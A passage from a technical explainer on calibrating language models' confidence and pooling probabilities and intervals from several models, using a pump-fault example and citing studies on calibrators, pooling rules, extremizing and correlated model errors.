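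For each of 22 combinations of model and task, Shen used 200 cases to look for a confidence threshold above which the model would, with 95% confidence, be wrong at most 10% of the time. Shen found no such threshold for any combination, even though Qwen2.5-14B got 91.8% of the science questions right. With the error limit raised to 20%, Shen found one for three combinations.

Simple calibrators can improve on raw reports with far fewer cases. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling needed about 10 cases per group to cut calibration error by more than a third. Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning (which replaces each report with the accuracy of all reports in its bin) needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. With 320 cases, Platt scaling had the lowest error, 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. These figures come from one model and 1,065 synthetic questions,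 so they are only a rough guide.

A calibrator must be tested on cases that were not used to fit it. Isotonic regression had a calibration error of zero on the cases Khan and Misri used to fit it, and 0.108 on others. Measured error is also unreliable on small test sets. With 25 cases, even a perfectly calibrated source could have a measured error of almost 0.20 by chance.

### What a calibrator cannot add

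Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with positive *a* never change the order of the reports. Shen proves that AUROC and the error rate among any given share of the most confident answers therefore stay the same. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two reports.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. On school maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 98.8% but was right 65.1% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.548. A calibrator would turn almost every one of its reports into about 0.65, which would hardly help to identify the wrong answers. The same model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.838 on such problems, so switching to them would help far more than any calibrator.

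Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, derive a limit on how well a score can rank answers:

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I/(2q(1 − q)))

Here q is the share of right answers, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which is 0 if the two are independent. With q = 0.7 and I = 0.01, AUROC is at most 0.65.

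A score that ranks answers backwards still contains information. On questions about obscure subjects, one score based on Gemma 2 9B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.175. The calibrator used by Srey and colleagues, which could reverse the order, raised the AUROC to 0.822. Improving a score whose AUROC is close to 0.5 requires other information, such as a second score.

For a yes-or-no event, a model with uninformative confidence can still be a useful source. Suppose half the pumps are faulty, and a model's "fault" and "no fault" verdicts are each right 80% of the time, whatever confidence it states. "Fault" then converts to a 0.8 probability of a fault, and "no fault" to 0.2. A source adds nothing only if its calibrated probability always equals the base rate, the overall share of faulty pumps.

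### Using a calibrator on other tasks

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) shows how much a calibrator depends on its task. The study fitted a histogram calibrator to Qwen3-8B's confidence on each of four question sets and tested each one on all four. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Calibrator fitted on | Tested on MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
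|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |

Five of the twelve transfers were worse than no calibration, and all five involved PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. A calibrator fitted on PopQA probably cuts confidence too sharply for easier questions. Calibrators transferred between MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, with almost no loss. Those that also used information about the model's reasoning, such as whether it had seriously considered two answers, usually transferred better.

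Sometimes only the confidence scale needs refitting. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a language model was trained on the records of eight models, including its own, to predict whether an answer was right. It worked well on two models absent from its training data, with calibration errors of 0.017 and 0.029. On a new set of questions, its calibration error was 0.105, but its AUROC was as good as that of a predictor trained on those questions. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new set, roughly 700 cases, cut the error to 0.031.

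### New model versions and prompts

Developers rarely publish calibration metrics, which would help users adjust to a new version. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed reports on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found none.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three models score the same research proposals. These were ratings of quality rather than confidence, but the same problems can affect a confidence score:

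- The scale can move. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. A new calibrator can correct this.
- The order can change. The old scores then cannot be converted, and the new version has to score the old cases again.
- The scores can lose their variety. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which no calibrator can repair.

About 200 calls on a fixed set of test cases were enough for Zhang and Yang to tell which problem they had.

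An average over models can hide a failure in one of them. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a system that uses a coding agent's first steps to predict whether the agent will succeed. Calibration gaps mostly differed little for agents outside the system's training data. But its success predictions for GPT-5 mini were off by 0.138 and its failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.111, even after a correction for each agent's success rate.

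A new prompt can invalidate a calibrator too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets confidence thresholds that guarantee an error rate below a chosen limit. Changing the prompt broke this guarantee, but recalibration could restore it. Long conversations may have a similar effect. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that calibration error rose significantly over five turns in two of three models.

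### A different base rate

Test sets often contain far more faults than a working plant does. If the base rate was π in the record and is π′ now, the correction is a shift in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Suppose half the pumps in the record were faulty, but only 5% of the plant's pumps are. A calibrated probability of 0.8 that a pump is faulty means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 5/95 gives odds of 0.21 to 1, a probability of 0.17.

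The formula assumes that the model still reports on faulty pumps and on sound ones as it did before. If the new faults are also harder to detect, the plant needs a new calibrator. Cao still found gaps after correcting for success rates, so a different base rate is not always the only problem.

### When the plant checks only some cases

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 pumps, and the plant inspects all 100 and finds 80 faulty. This record contains no results for the 900 pumps that the model cleared. Now suppose technicians also open 50 of those 900 because they sound rough, and find 15 faulty. An estimate based on those 50 would put the fault rate among cleared pumps at 30%. If 45 of the 900 are faulty, the true rate is 5%.

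The bias arises because the technicians chose pumps using information that the model's report did not contain. If the report alone had determined which pumps they opened, the share of faults at each level of confidence would still be a fair estimate. The plant can correct the bias by inspecting some of the unflagged pumps at random. A sample of 90 would contain four or five faults on average, enough to show that the rate is far below 30%. When fitting one calibrator to all the cases, the plant should count each of these 90 pumps ten times, because each represents ten unflagged pumps.

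Acting on a warning can also distort the record. If the plant stops every flagged pump, none of them will reach 85 °C, and correct warnings will look like false alarms. The plant can avoid this with an inspection that shows whether each pump had a fault.

### When the truth is rarely known

If real outcomes are scarce, the plant can test models on cases with known answers, such as logs from pumps that engineers later took apart. The cases should resemble current ones, and they should not be public, because a model may have seen public answers in training. Results from constructed cases can be misleading. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on their constructed cases, but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

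If the target event is a fault within 30 days and the plant collects five reports a day, it takes about 70 days to build a record of 200 completed cases. The developer may have replaced the model by then, so the plant should save the inputs and run each new version on the old cases. It should also leave out cases whose 30 days are not yet over. A fault is known as soon as it happens, but a pump can be counted as sound only after the full 30 days, so including recent cases would overstate the fault rate.

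A language model can also grade the answers, with a correction for its mistakes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) uses a sample of hand-checked answers to estimate how often a grader passes right answers and wrong ones. If the grader passes 95% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 65% of all answers, the share of answers that are right is (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60.

Without such a correction, poor labels can seem better than they are. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half the labels for a set of science questions, calibration error still fell by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 27 with clean labels, but AUROC fell by 15 points. The raw scores were so badly calibrated that even a nearly useless calibrator could reduce the error.

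Agreement between models can be measured without labels. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes research by Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues, who compared a model's answers with those of similar models from other companies. Disagreement revealed confident errors that the model repeated every time it was asked. The method worked best on questions with a single correct answer.

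It is even possible to estimate accuracy from agreement, but only under a strong assumption. If two models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently, they agree with probability A₁₂, where

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three models give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies if each model is right more than half the time. If every pair agrees on 68% of questions, each model must be right 80% of the time.

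If the models share mistakes, this estimate is too high. If three models were each right only 70% of the time, and each pair were wrong together on 14% of questions instead of the 9% expected by chance, each pair would also agree on 68% of questions. Because the agreement rates would be identical, only cases with known outcomes could distinguish these models from more accurate ones that don't share mistakes.

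## Rules for pooling probabilities and intervals

Once each source has its own calibrator, the plant may have three probabilities of the same fault, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A pooling rule is a formula that combines them into one. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews rules for two purposes: forming a consensus within a group and making use of experts' opinions. The plant has the second purpose, since it only needs to estimate the chance of a fault and doesn't need to treat the models fairly.

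### Three rules and one example

The weighted average, or linear pool, is

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, the three reports give 0.70.

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities:

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

The three reports have odds of 1, 2.33 and 9 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 2.76 to 1, or a probability of 0.73.

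The third rule adds up the sources' evidence. If L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, the evidence from source i is Lᵢ − L₀, the distance its report has moved from the base rate. For n sources,

L = L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀) = ΣLᵢ − (n − 1)L₀

The subtraction is necessary because every report includes the base rate, which should count only once. If 20% of pumps are faulty, the base-rate odds are 0.25, and the pooled odds are (1 × 2.33 × 9)/0.25² = 336 to 1. The report of 0.5 is evidence for a fault because its odds are four times the base-rate odds.

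| Rule | Reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Three reports of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Adding evidence, base rate 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Adding evidence, base rate 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Adding evidence is correct if the sources' reports are independent both among faulty pumps and among sound ones. If they aren't, adding counts some evidence more than once.

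The last two rules are sensitive to extreme reports. If the first source's probability were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the linear pool would fall to 0.53 and the logarithmic pool to 0.22. Capping calibrated probabilities limits this effect.

### What each rule preserves

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare these rules by the properties they satisfy. They call the third rule multiplicative pooling.

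The simplest property is agreement, which means that if every source gives a probability of 0.7, the pooled probability should also be 0.7. The linear and logarithmic pools satisfy this, but adding evidence does not.

Pooling rules also differ in whether it matters if new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is nine times as likely from a sound pump as from a faulty one. If the sources first update their reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they get 0.10, 0.21 and 0.50, which average 0.27. If the plant averages the original reports and then updates the average, it gets 0.21. The logarithmic pool gives 0.23 in either order. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule for which the order doesn't matter.

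If only the third source learns of the test, its report falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the logarithmic pool becomes 0.57, because the test counts for only a third of its full weight. Adding evidence gives 0.974 whether this source or the plant accounts for the test.

The last property concerns merged categories. Suppose two models assign these probabilities:

| | Worn bearing | Misaligned shaft | No fault |
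|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Both models give a total fault probability of 0.7. The linear pool gives 0.7 whether the plant merges the two causes before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 0.7 if the plant merges them first and 0.62 if it pools first. Whoever designs the list of answers could therefore change the logarithmic pool's result by splitting a category.

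| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Adding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a probability on which all sources agree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same result if all sources learn a finding before or after pooling | No | Yes | Only if the base rate changes too |
| Same result if one source learns a finding before pooling or the plant adds it afterwards | No | No | Yes |
| Same result if categories merge before or after pooling | Yes | No | No |

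No pooling rule has every desirable property. Dietrich and List cite a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that preserve agreement and make the pooled probability of an event depend only on the sources' probabilities of that event. But the result of a linear pool depends on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling, unless the pool puts all the weight on one source.

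Linear pools also can't give each model more weight in its own specialty. If the plant took the bearing probability from Model A and the shaft probability from Model B, the probabilities of the three outcomes would add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 instead of 1.

For a single yes-or-no event, there are no categories to merge, and the logarithmic pool preserves both agreement and consistency under shared evidence. The remaining choice is whether to preserve agreement or add evidence, which Dietrich and List argue depends on what information the sources have. If two models use the same maintenance log but interpret it differently, the logarithmic pool is reasonable. If one uses the log, the other uses vibration data, and both report 0.9, the pooled probability should be above 0.9. Most real cases fall between these two, and neither rule is right for them.

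Dietrich and List accept the linear pool as a fair compromise but see no justification for it as a way of tracking the truth. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, disagree and favour the linear pool because, unlike other rules, it preserves a consensus about what the evidence supports.

### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Suppose 50 of 100 pumps are faulty, and two models each report a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 that a given pump is faulty. Each model correctly classifies 80% of the faulty pumps and 80% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are independent.

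| Reports | Average | Faulty pumps | Sound pumps | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 | 2 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 32 | 6% |

Each model is perfectly calibrated, so 40 of the 50 pumps to which it gives 0.8 are faulty. But their average is underconfident, because 94% of the pumps with an average of 0.8 are faulty.

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the proof to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth.

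A source with no information about individual pumps gives the base rate every time, while a source with more information gives probabilities further from it. A pool that uses all the information from two sources should therefore vary at least as much as the better one, but averaging reduces variation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.30 for each model's reports, 0.25 for their average, and 0.36 for the correct probabilities.

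Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution, with parameters fitted on past cases. Parameters of 1 and 1 leave the average unchanged. Parameters of 3 and 3 change an average of 0.8 to 0.942 and an average of 0.2 to 0.058, which are almost exactly the right values in this example.

The proof applies only to calibrated sources. If the sources are overconfident, their average may already be well calibrated, because averaging adds underconfidence that cancels the overconfidence. Pushing the average closer to 0 or 1 would then make it worse. The plant should therefore calibrate each source before deciding how far to push the average.

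### How far to push the average

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability away from a middle value, which should be the base rate rather than 0.5. In an example from Satopää and Ungar, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the pooled probability should move up, even though 0.30 is closer to 0 than to 1.

The right pooled probability depends on how much information the sources share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that comes up heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The pooled probability should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw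 different flips. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

Their partial-information model generalises this example. It imagines a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. The total has a variance of 1, and each forecaster sees a part of the pool that accounts for a share δ of it. If the visible part adds up to X, the unseen part has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − δ, so the forecaster's probability is

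p = Φ(X/√(1 − δ))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The last ingredient is λ, the share of one forecaster's evidence that another also sees. For n forecasters, the best pooled probability is

p = Φ( [ΣXᵢ/(1 + (n − 1)λ)] / √(1 − nδ/(1 + (n − 1)λ)) )

The numerator corrects the sum for double-counted evidence, and the denominator reflects how much evidence no forecaster has seen. If two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and both report 0.8, the pooled probability is 0.80 with complete overlap, 0.89 with half overlap and 0.99 with no overlap.

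On the log-odds scale, a discount factor d can play the same role as the correction for overlap:

L = L₀ + d Σ(Lᵢ − L₀)

Setting d = 1 gives the full addition of evidence, and d = 1/n gives the equally weighted logarithmic pool. For reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and a base rate of 0.2, d = 0.5 gives 0.90, between the 0.73 of the logarithmic pool and the 0.997 of full addition. A starting value based on the partial-information model is d = 1/(1 + (n − 1)λ), which is 0.5 for three sources with half overlap. This value is only approximate because that model doesn't use log-odds, so fitting d on past cases is better. Measured correlations between language models can also help in choosing d.

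Satopää and colleagues proved that, under their model, moving an average slightly away from 0.5 is more likely to improve it than worsen it, unless all the forecasters have the same amount of information. They tested their partial-information pool on 44 elite forecasters' predictions of 123 world events. Its Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the average in log-odds and 0.132 for the plain average. The improvement is modest and the sample is small. They also assumed a starting probability of 0.5, although only 23 of the events occurred, so a version with a more realistic base rate might have done better.

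A multiplier fitted to one group of forecasters may not suit another. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion, cites a study in which the best multiplier for the average log-odds was between 1.16 and 3.92. The two ends of that range give pooled probabilities of 0.76 and 0.98 for the reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

### When to push toward the base rate

Shared evidence can make even the plain average too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that also applies to pumps. Two models estimate the probability that a new pump will fail, based on what happened to other pumps of the same make. Each starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate, so after k failures among n pumps, its estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

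Model A has data on two pumps, both of which failed, and reports a 3/4 probability of failure. Model B has data on one pump that failed and one that didn't, and reports 2/4. The average of the two probabilities is 0.625.

- If the models saw four different pumps, three of the four failed. The correct probability is 4/6, or 0.667, which is further from the starting probability of 0.5 than the average.
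- If they saw one pump in common, it must have failed, because both of Model A's pumps did. Two of the three different pumps failed, so the correct probability is 3/5, or 0.60, which is closer to 0.5 than the average.

In the second case, the average counts the shared failure twice.

Moving the average toward the base rate is also right when the best-informed source is the least extreme. Suppose the base rate is 0.5, one model has read only the maintenance log and reports 0.9, and another has read both the log and the sensor data and reports 0.6. If the second model made full use of the log, the plant should use 0.6 instead of the average, 0.75.

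With enough past cases, a regression can learn these adjustments. Lichtendahl and colleagues trained three statistical models to predict defaults among about a million home loans and defects among 73,000 used cars. They then fitted several pooling rules to the models' predictions. Their own rule transforms each probability, takes a weighted sum that includes the base rate, and transforms the result back. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on new cases, where lower is better.

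| Method | Loans | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Linear pool with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Log-odds pool with a fitted multiplier | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' rule | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

The plain average did worse than the best single model on both tasks. Fitting the weights gave a larger improvement over the plain average than any of the more complicated formulas gave over the fitted weights. Lichtendahl and colleagues' rule produced a result further from the base rate than the average in about 80% of cases and closer to it in the other 20%, so a rule that always extremizes would often have moved the result in the wrong direction.

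### Averaging endpoints or mixing distributions

Suppose two models forecast how many litres of coolant a pump will lose this week, and their 90% intervals are 10 to 20 and 30 to 40. There are two simple ways to combine these intervals.

Averaging the two lower endpoints and the two upper endpoints separately gives an interval of 20 to 30. Mixing the distributions means treating each model as having a 50% chance of being right. If both distributions are normal, the central 90% of the mixture runs from about 11 to 39.

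The averaged interval runs from 20 to 30 litres. Each model assigns a probability of only about 5% to a loss in that range, as does the mixture, so labelling the interval "90%" would contradict both models.

The two methods correspond to the rules for probabilities. The linear pool of two distributions is their mixture. The logarithmic pool of two normal distributions with the same width is a normal distribution halfway between them, which here gives exactly 20 to 30. Adding evidence, with no prior preference among values, gives a narrower interval of 21.5 to 28.5. That would make sense for two independent measurements that differ by chance, but these two are too far apart for that to be plausible.

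The choice between mixing and averaging can change a decision. If the plant must act when the loss exceeds 33 litres, the mixture gives this a probability of 37%, while the averaged interval implies 0.4%. The choice hardly matters when the models roughly agree. For intervals of 10 to 20 and 12 to 22, averaging gives 11 to 21 and mixing gives 10.7 to 21.3.

If the plant needs only the probability of passing a threshold, it can convert each interval into that probability and then use any of the pooling rules. The linear pool then gives the same answer as mixing the distributions. If both sources are calibrated, that answer is underconfident for the same reason as before. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) corrects this by applying the Beta transformation to whole distributions. However, *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) reports that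 the plain linear pool is still more widely used.

### Merging intervals by majority vote

If the plant has only the intervals and doesn't want to assume a distribution, it can use the method in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024), which keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals. If a third model gives 15 to 35 litres, the values in at least two of the three intervals are 15 to 20 and 30 to 35. The result can have a gap, as it does here, but it is always a single interval if all the input intervals share at least one value.

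Majority voting guarantees a minimum level of coverage, however strongly the models' errors are related. Suppose each of three models gives a 90% interval on 1,000 days. Each misses on at most about 100 days, so there are at most about 300 misses. The majority vote fails only when at least two intervals miss on the same day, which can happen on at most about 150 days. The merged set therefore contains the true value at least 85% of the time.

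If each interval misses with probability at most α, the merged set has coverage of at least 1 − 2α. For an odd number K of intervals, the bound is slightly higher, at 1 − 2αK/(K + 1).

Actual coverage is often higher than the bound. Three 90% intervals would give a combined coverage of 97% if their misses were independent and 90% if the intervals were identical. To guarantee 90% from three intervals, the plant would need each to have about 93.3% coverage.

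The guarantee depends on how often the input intervals actually contain the truth, not on their stated confidence. If three models' "90%" intervals each contain the truth only 75% of the time, the merged set is only guaranteed to contain it at least 62.5% of the time. The plant should therefore apply a conformal adjustment to each model's intervals before merging them.

With two intervals, a majority vote keeps only the values that both contain, so the merged set is their intersection. If the intervals are 10 to 20 and 30 to 40, the merged set is empty. Two intervals that don't overlap can't both contain the true value, so two models with true 90% coverage can produce them at most 20% of the time. If it happens more often, at least one model's intervals are too narrow, and this can be detected before the outcomes are known.

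A better model's vote can carry more weight, as long as the plant sets the weights before seeing the intervals. Choosing the narrowest interval afterwards would invalidate the guarantee. Gasparin and Ramdas also prove that requiring a randomly chosen share of the votes, instead of more than half, preserves the inputs' full coverage of 1 − α. They recommend random thresholds for automated pipelines but not when people are involved, because someone could rerun the procedure until it gave the answer they wanted.

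### Combining probability ranges

Suppose one model gives the probability of a fault as 0.4 to 0.8 and another as 0.5 to 0.9. Three simple options are to take the intersection (0.5 to 0.8), take the union (0.4 to 0.9), or discount each range before combining them. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) includes such imprecise probabilities in its survey of pooling methods.

The intersection, 0.5 to 0.8, is appropriate if both ranges are valid bounds on the same probability. If one model gives 0.1 to 0.3 and the other gives 0.4 to 0.8, the intersection is empty, so at least one range must be wrong.

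The union of these conflicting ranges, with the gap filled in, is 0.1 to 0.8. This combined range is valid if at least one model is right, and it keeps the disagreement visible. But adding more models never narrows it, so with many models it may end up close to 0 to 1.

Discounting widens each range according to how far the plant trusts the source. If the source is reliable with probability r, and the true probability could be anything if it isn't, a range from l to u becomes

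rl to ru + (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the range 0.4 to 0.8 becomes 0.32 to 0.84, and 0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0.08 to 0.44. These now overlap between 0.32 and 0.44, a narrow range even though the two models contradict each other. The overlap also depends on r, and with r = 0.6 it would be 0.24 to 0.58. When the original ranges conflict, it is therefore safer to log the conflict and use the union than to rely on the overlap.

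None of these methods adds the models' evidence together. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 and two models with independent evidence both report 0.7 to 0.8. The intersection and the union are both 0.7 to 0.8. Adding the evidence gives 0.84 at the lower end and 0.94 at the upper end, a range entirely above the original reports.

### Uncertainty about what a hedge is worth

A calibrated hedge has a probability that is itself uncertain. In the earlier example, the calibrator gave "probable" a Beta(8, 6) distribution, with a mean of 0.57, after only four warnings. Suppose that the base rate is 0.5 and that a second source with independent evidence has a calibrated probability of 0.9. A simulation can carry the uncertainty through the pooling rule:

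1. Draw a value q from Beta(8, 6) as the possible success rate of "probable".
2. Pool q with 0.9. Adding evidence gives odds of 9q/(1 − q).
3. Convert the odds to a probability and store it.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

If several reports from the same model use the word "probable", each run should use the same q for all of them, because the uncertainty is about one shared number.

About 90% of the pooled probabilities fall between 0.83 and 0.97. Their average is about 0.92, almost the same as pooling the mean of 0.57 directly, so the simulation hardly changes the estimate. However, it shows whether more data on past uses of "probable" could change the decision. If the plant stops a pump at 0.95, it would let this one run, but about a fifth of the simulated values are above 0.95. It may be worth checking more past uses before relying on that decision.

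The distribution for "probable" is wide because the word has a short track record, not because of the model's evidence about this pump. Faults followed 55 of the 100 warnings that used "likely", and the distribution for that word had a mean of 0.56 and was much narrower. Weighting the words by inverse variance would give "likely" about seven times the weight of "probable", although both indicate about the same probability of a fault. The distance between the calibrated probability and the base rate measures the strength of the evidence.

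Adding the parameters of Beta distributions causes a similar error. Representing the second source's 0.9 as Beta(9, 1) and adding it to Beta(8, 6) gives Beta(17, 7), with a mean of 0.71. This treats past uses of a word as if they were repeated inspections of this pump. Pooling the probabilities as independent evidence gives 0.92.

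## Correlated errors between models

Adding the evidence from two models assumes that their errors are independent, but language models' errors are often correlated. The models learn from much of the same text, so if a widely copied maintenance guide wrongly calls a rattle harmless, both may repeat the error. Developers also use similar architectures and training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. If a model reads another's answer before giving its own, its report partly repeats what it read.

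Suppose two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the probability that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to two models that each give the wrong verdict on 20% of pumps.

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
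|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 17% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for one model alone and 94% for two independent models. This is a discount factor of 0.69 on the log-odds scale. The approximate formula for the discount is d = 1/(1 + (n − 1)λ), where λ is the share of evidence the models have in common. It gives 0.71 for two models if the error correlation is used as λ.

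### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if errors were random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

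Some of this overlap arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, or because models prefer certain answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounted for letter preferences in a small test on graduate-level science questions. On the 15 of 46 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times (67%), when their letter preferences would predict 31%. Each model also tended to repeat these shared mistakes when asked again, so measuring sampling agreement would not have exposed them. A few questions may have had wrong answer keys, which would make the models look less accurate than they were.

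Errors were even more alike in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

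A plant that needs a yes-or-no verdict can't use these percentages directly, because models that get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same wrong answer. It needs to measure how often the models are wrong on the same pumps.

Correlations between the errors of probability forecasts can also mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate. Two calibrated models that each report 0.8 or 0.2, and make their mistakes independently, would have errors that correlate at 0.64 when half the events occur. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that the models share 77% of their evidence, and using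 it as λ would discount their reports too heavily.

### How much a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which Kohli converts into an effective number of independent votes:

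n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The number of independent votes the panel is worth is the number of models multiplied by the approximate discount factor, which is 0.24 here. With a correlation of 0.391 between models, the panel can never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many models it includes.

All nine models gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate models with independent errors would be right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. Across all items, the majority vote was right on 72.0%, the best single model on 71.8%, and a simulated panel with independent errors on about 94%. Methods that weighted the models by accuracy or estimated their error patterns closed at most 11% of such gaps between real and independent panels.

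The sentence pairs are often ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when the task was instead to choose the better of two responses.

Pairwise correlations can still understate how often a whole panel fails. Imagine three models that are each wrong on two of four equally common types of pump:

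| Pump type | Models wrong in plant A | Models wrong in plant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | Only the first | First and second |
| 3 | Only the second | First and third |
| 4 | Only the third | Second and third |

In both plants, each model is wrong half the time and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But all three are wrong together on 25% of pumps in plant A and never in plant B.

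Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems. A statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% figure comes from just 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, the result suggests that pairwise correlations can underestimate joint failures. For a large panel, it is therefore safer to fit the discount on past cases with all the models' reports than to calculate it from pairwise correlations.

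### Models from different families

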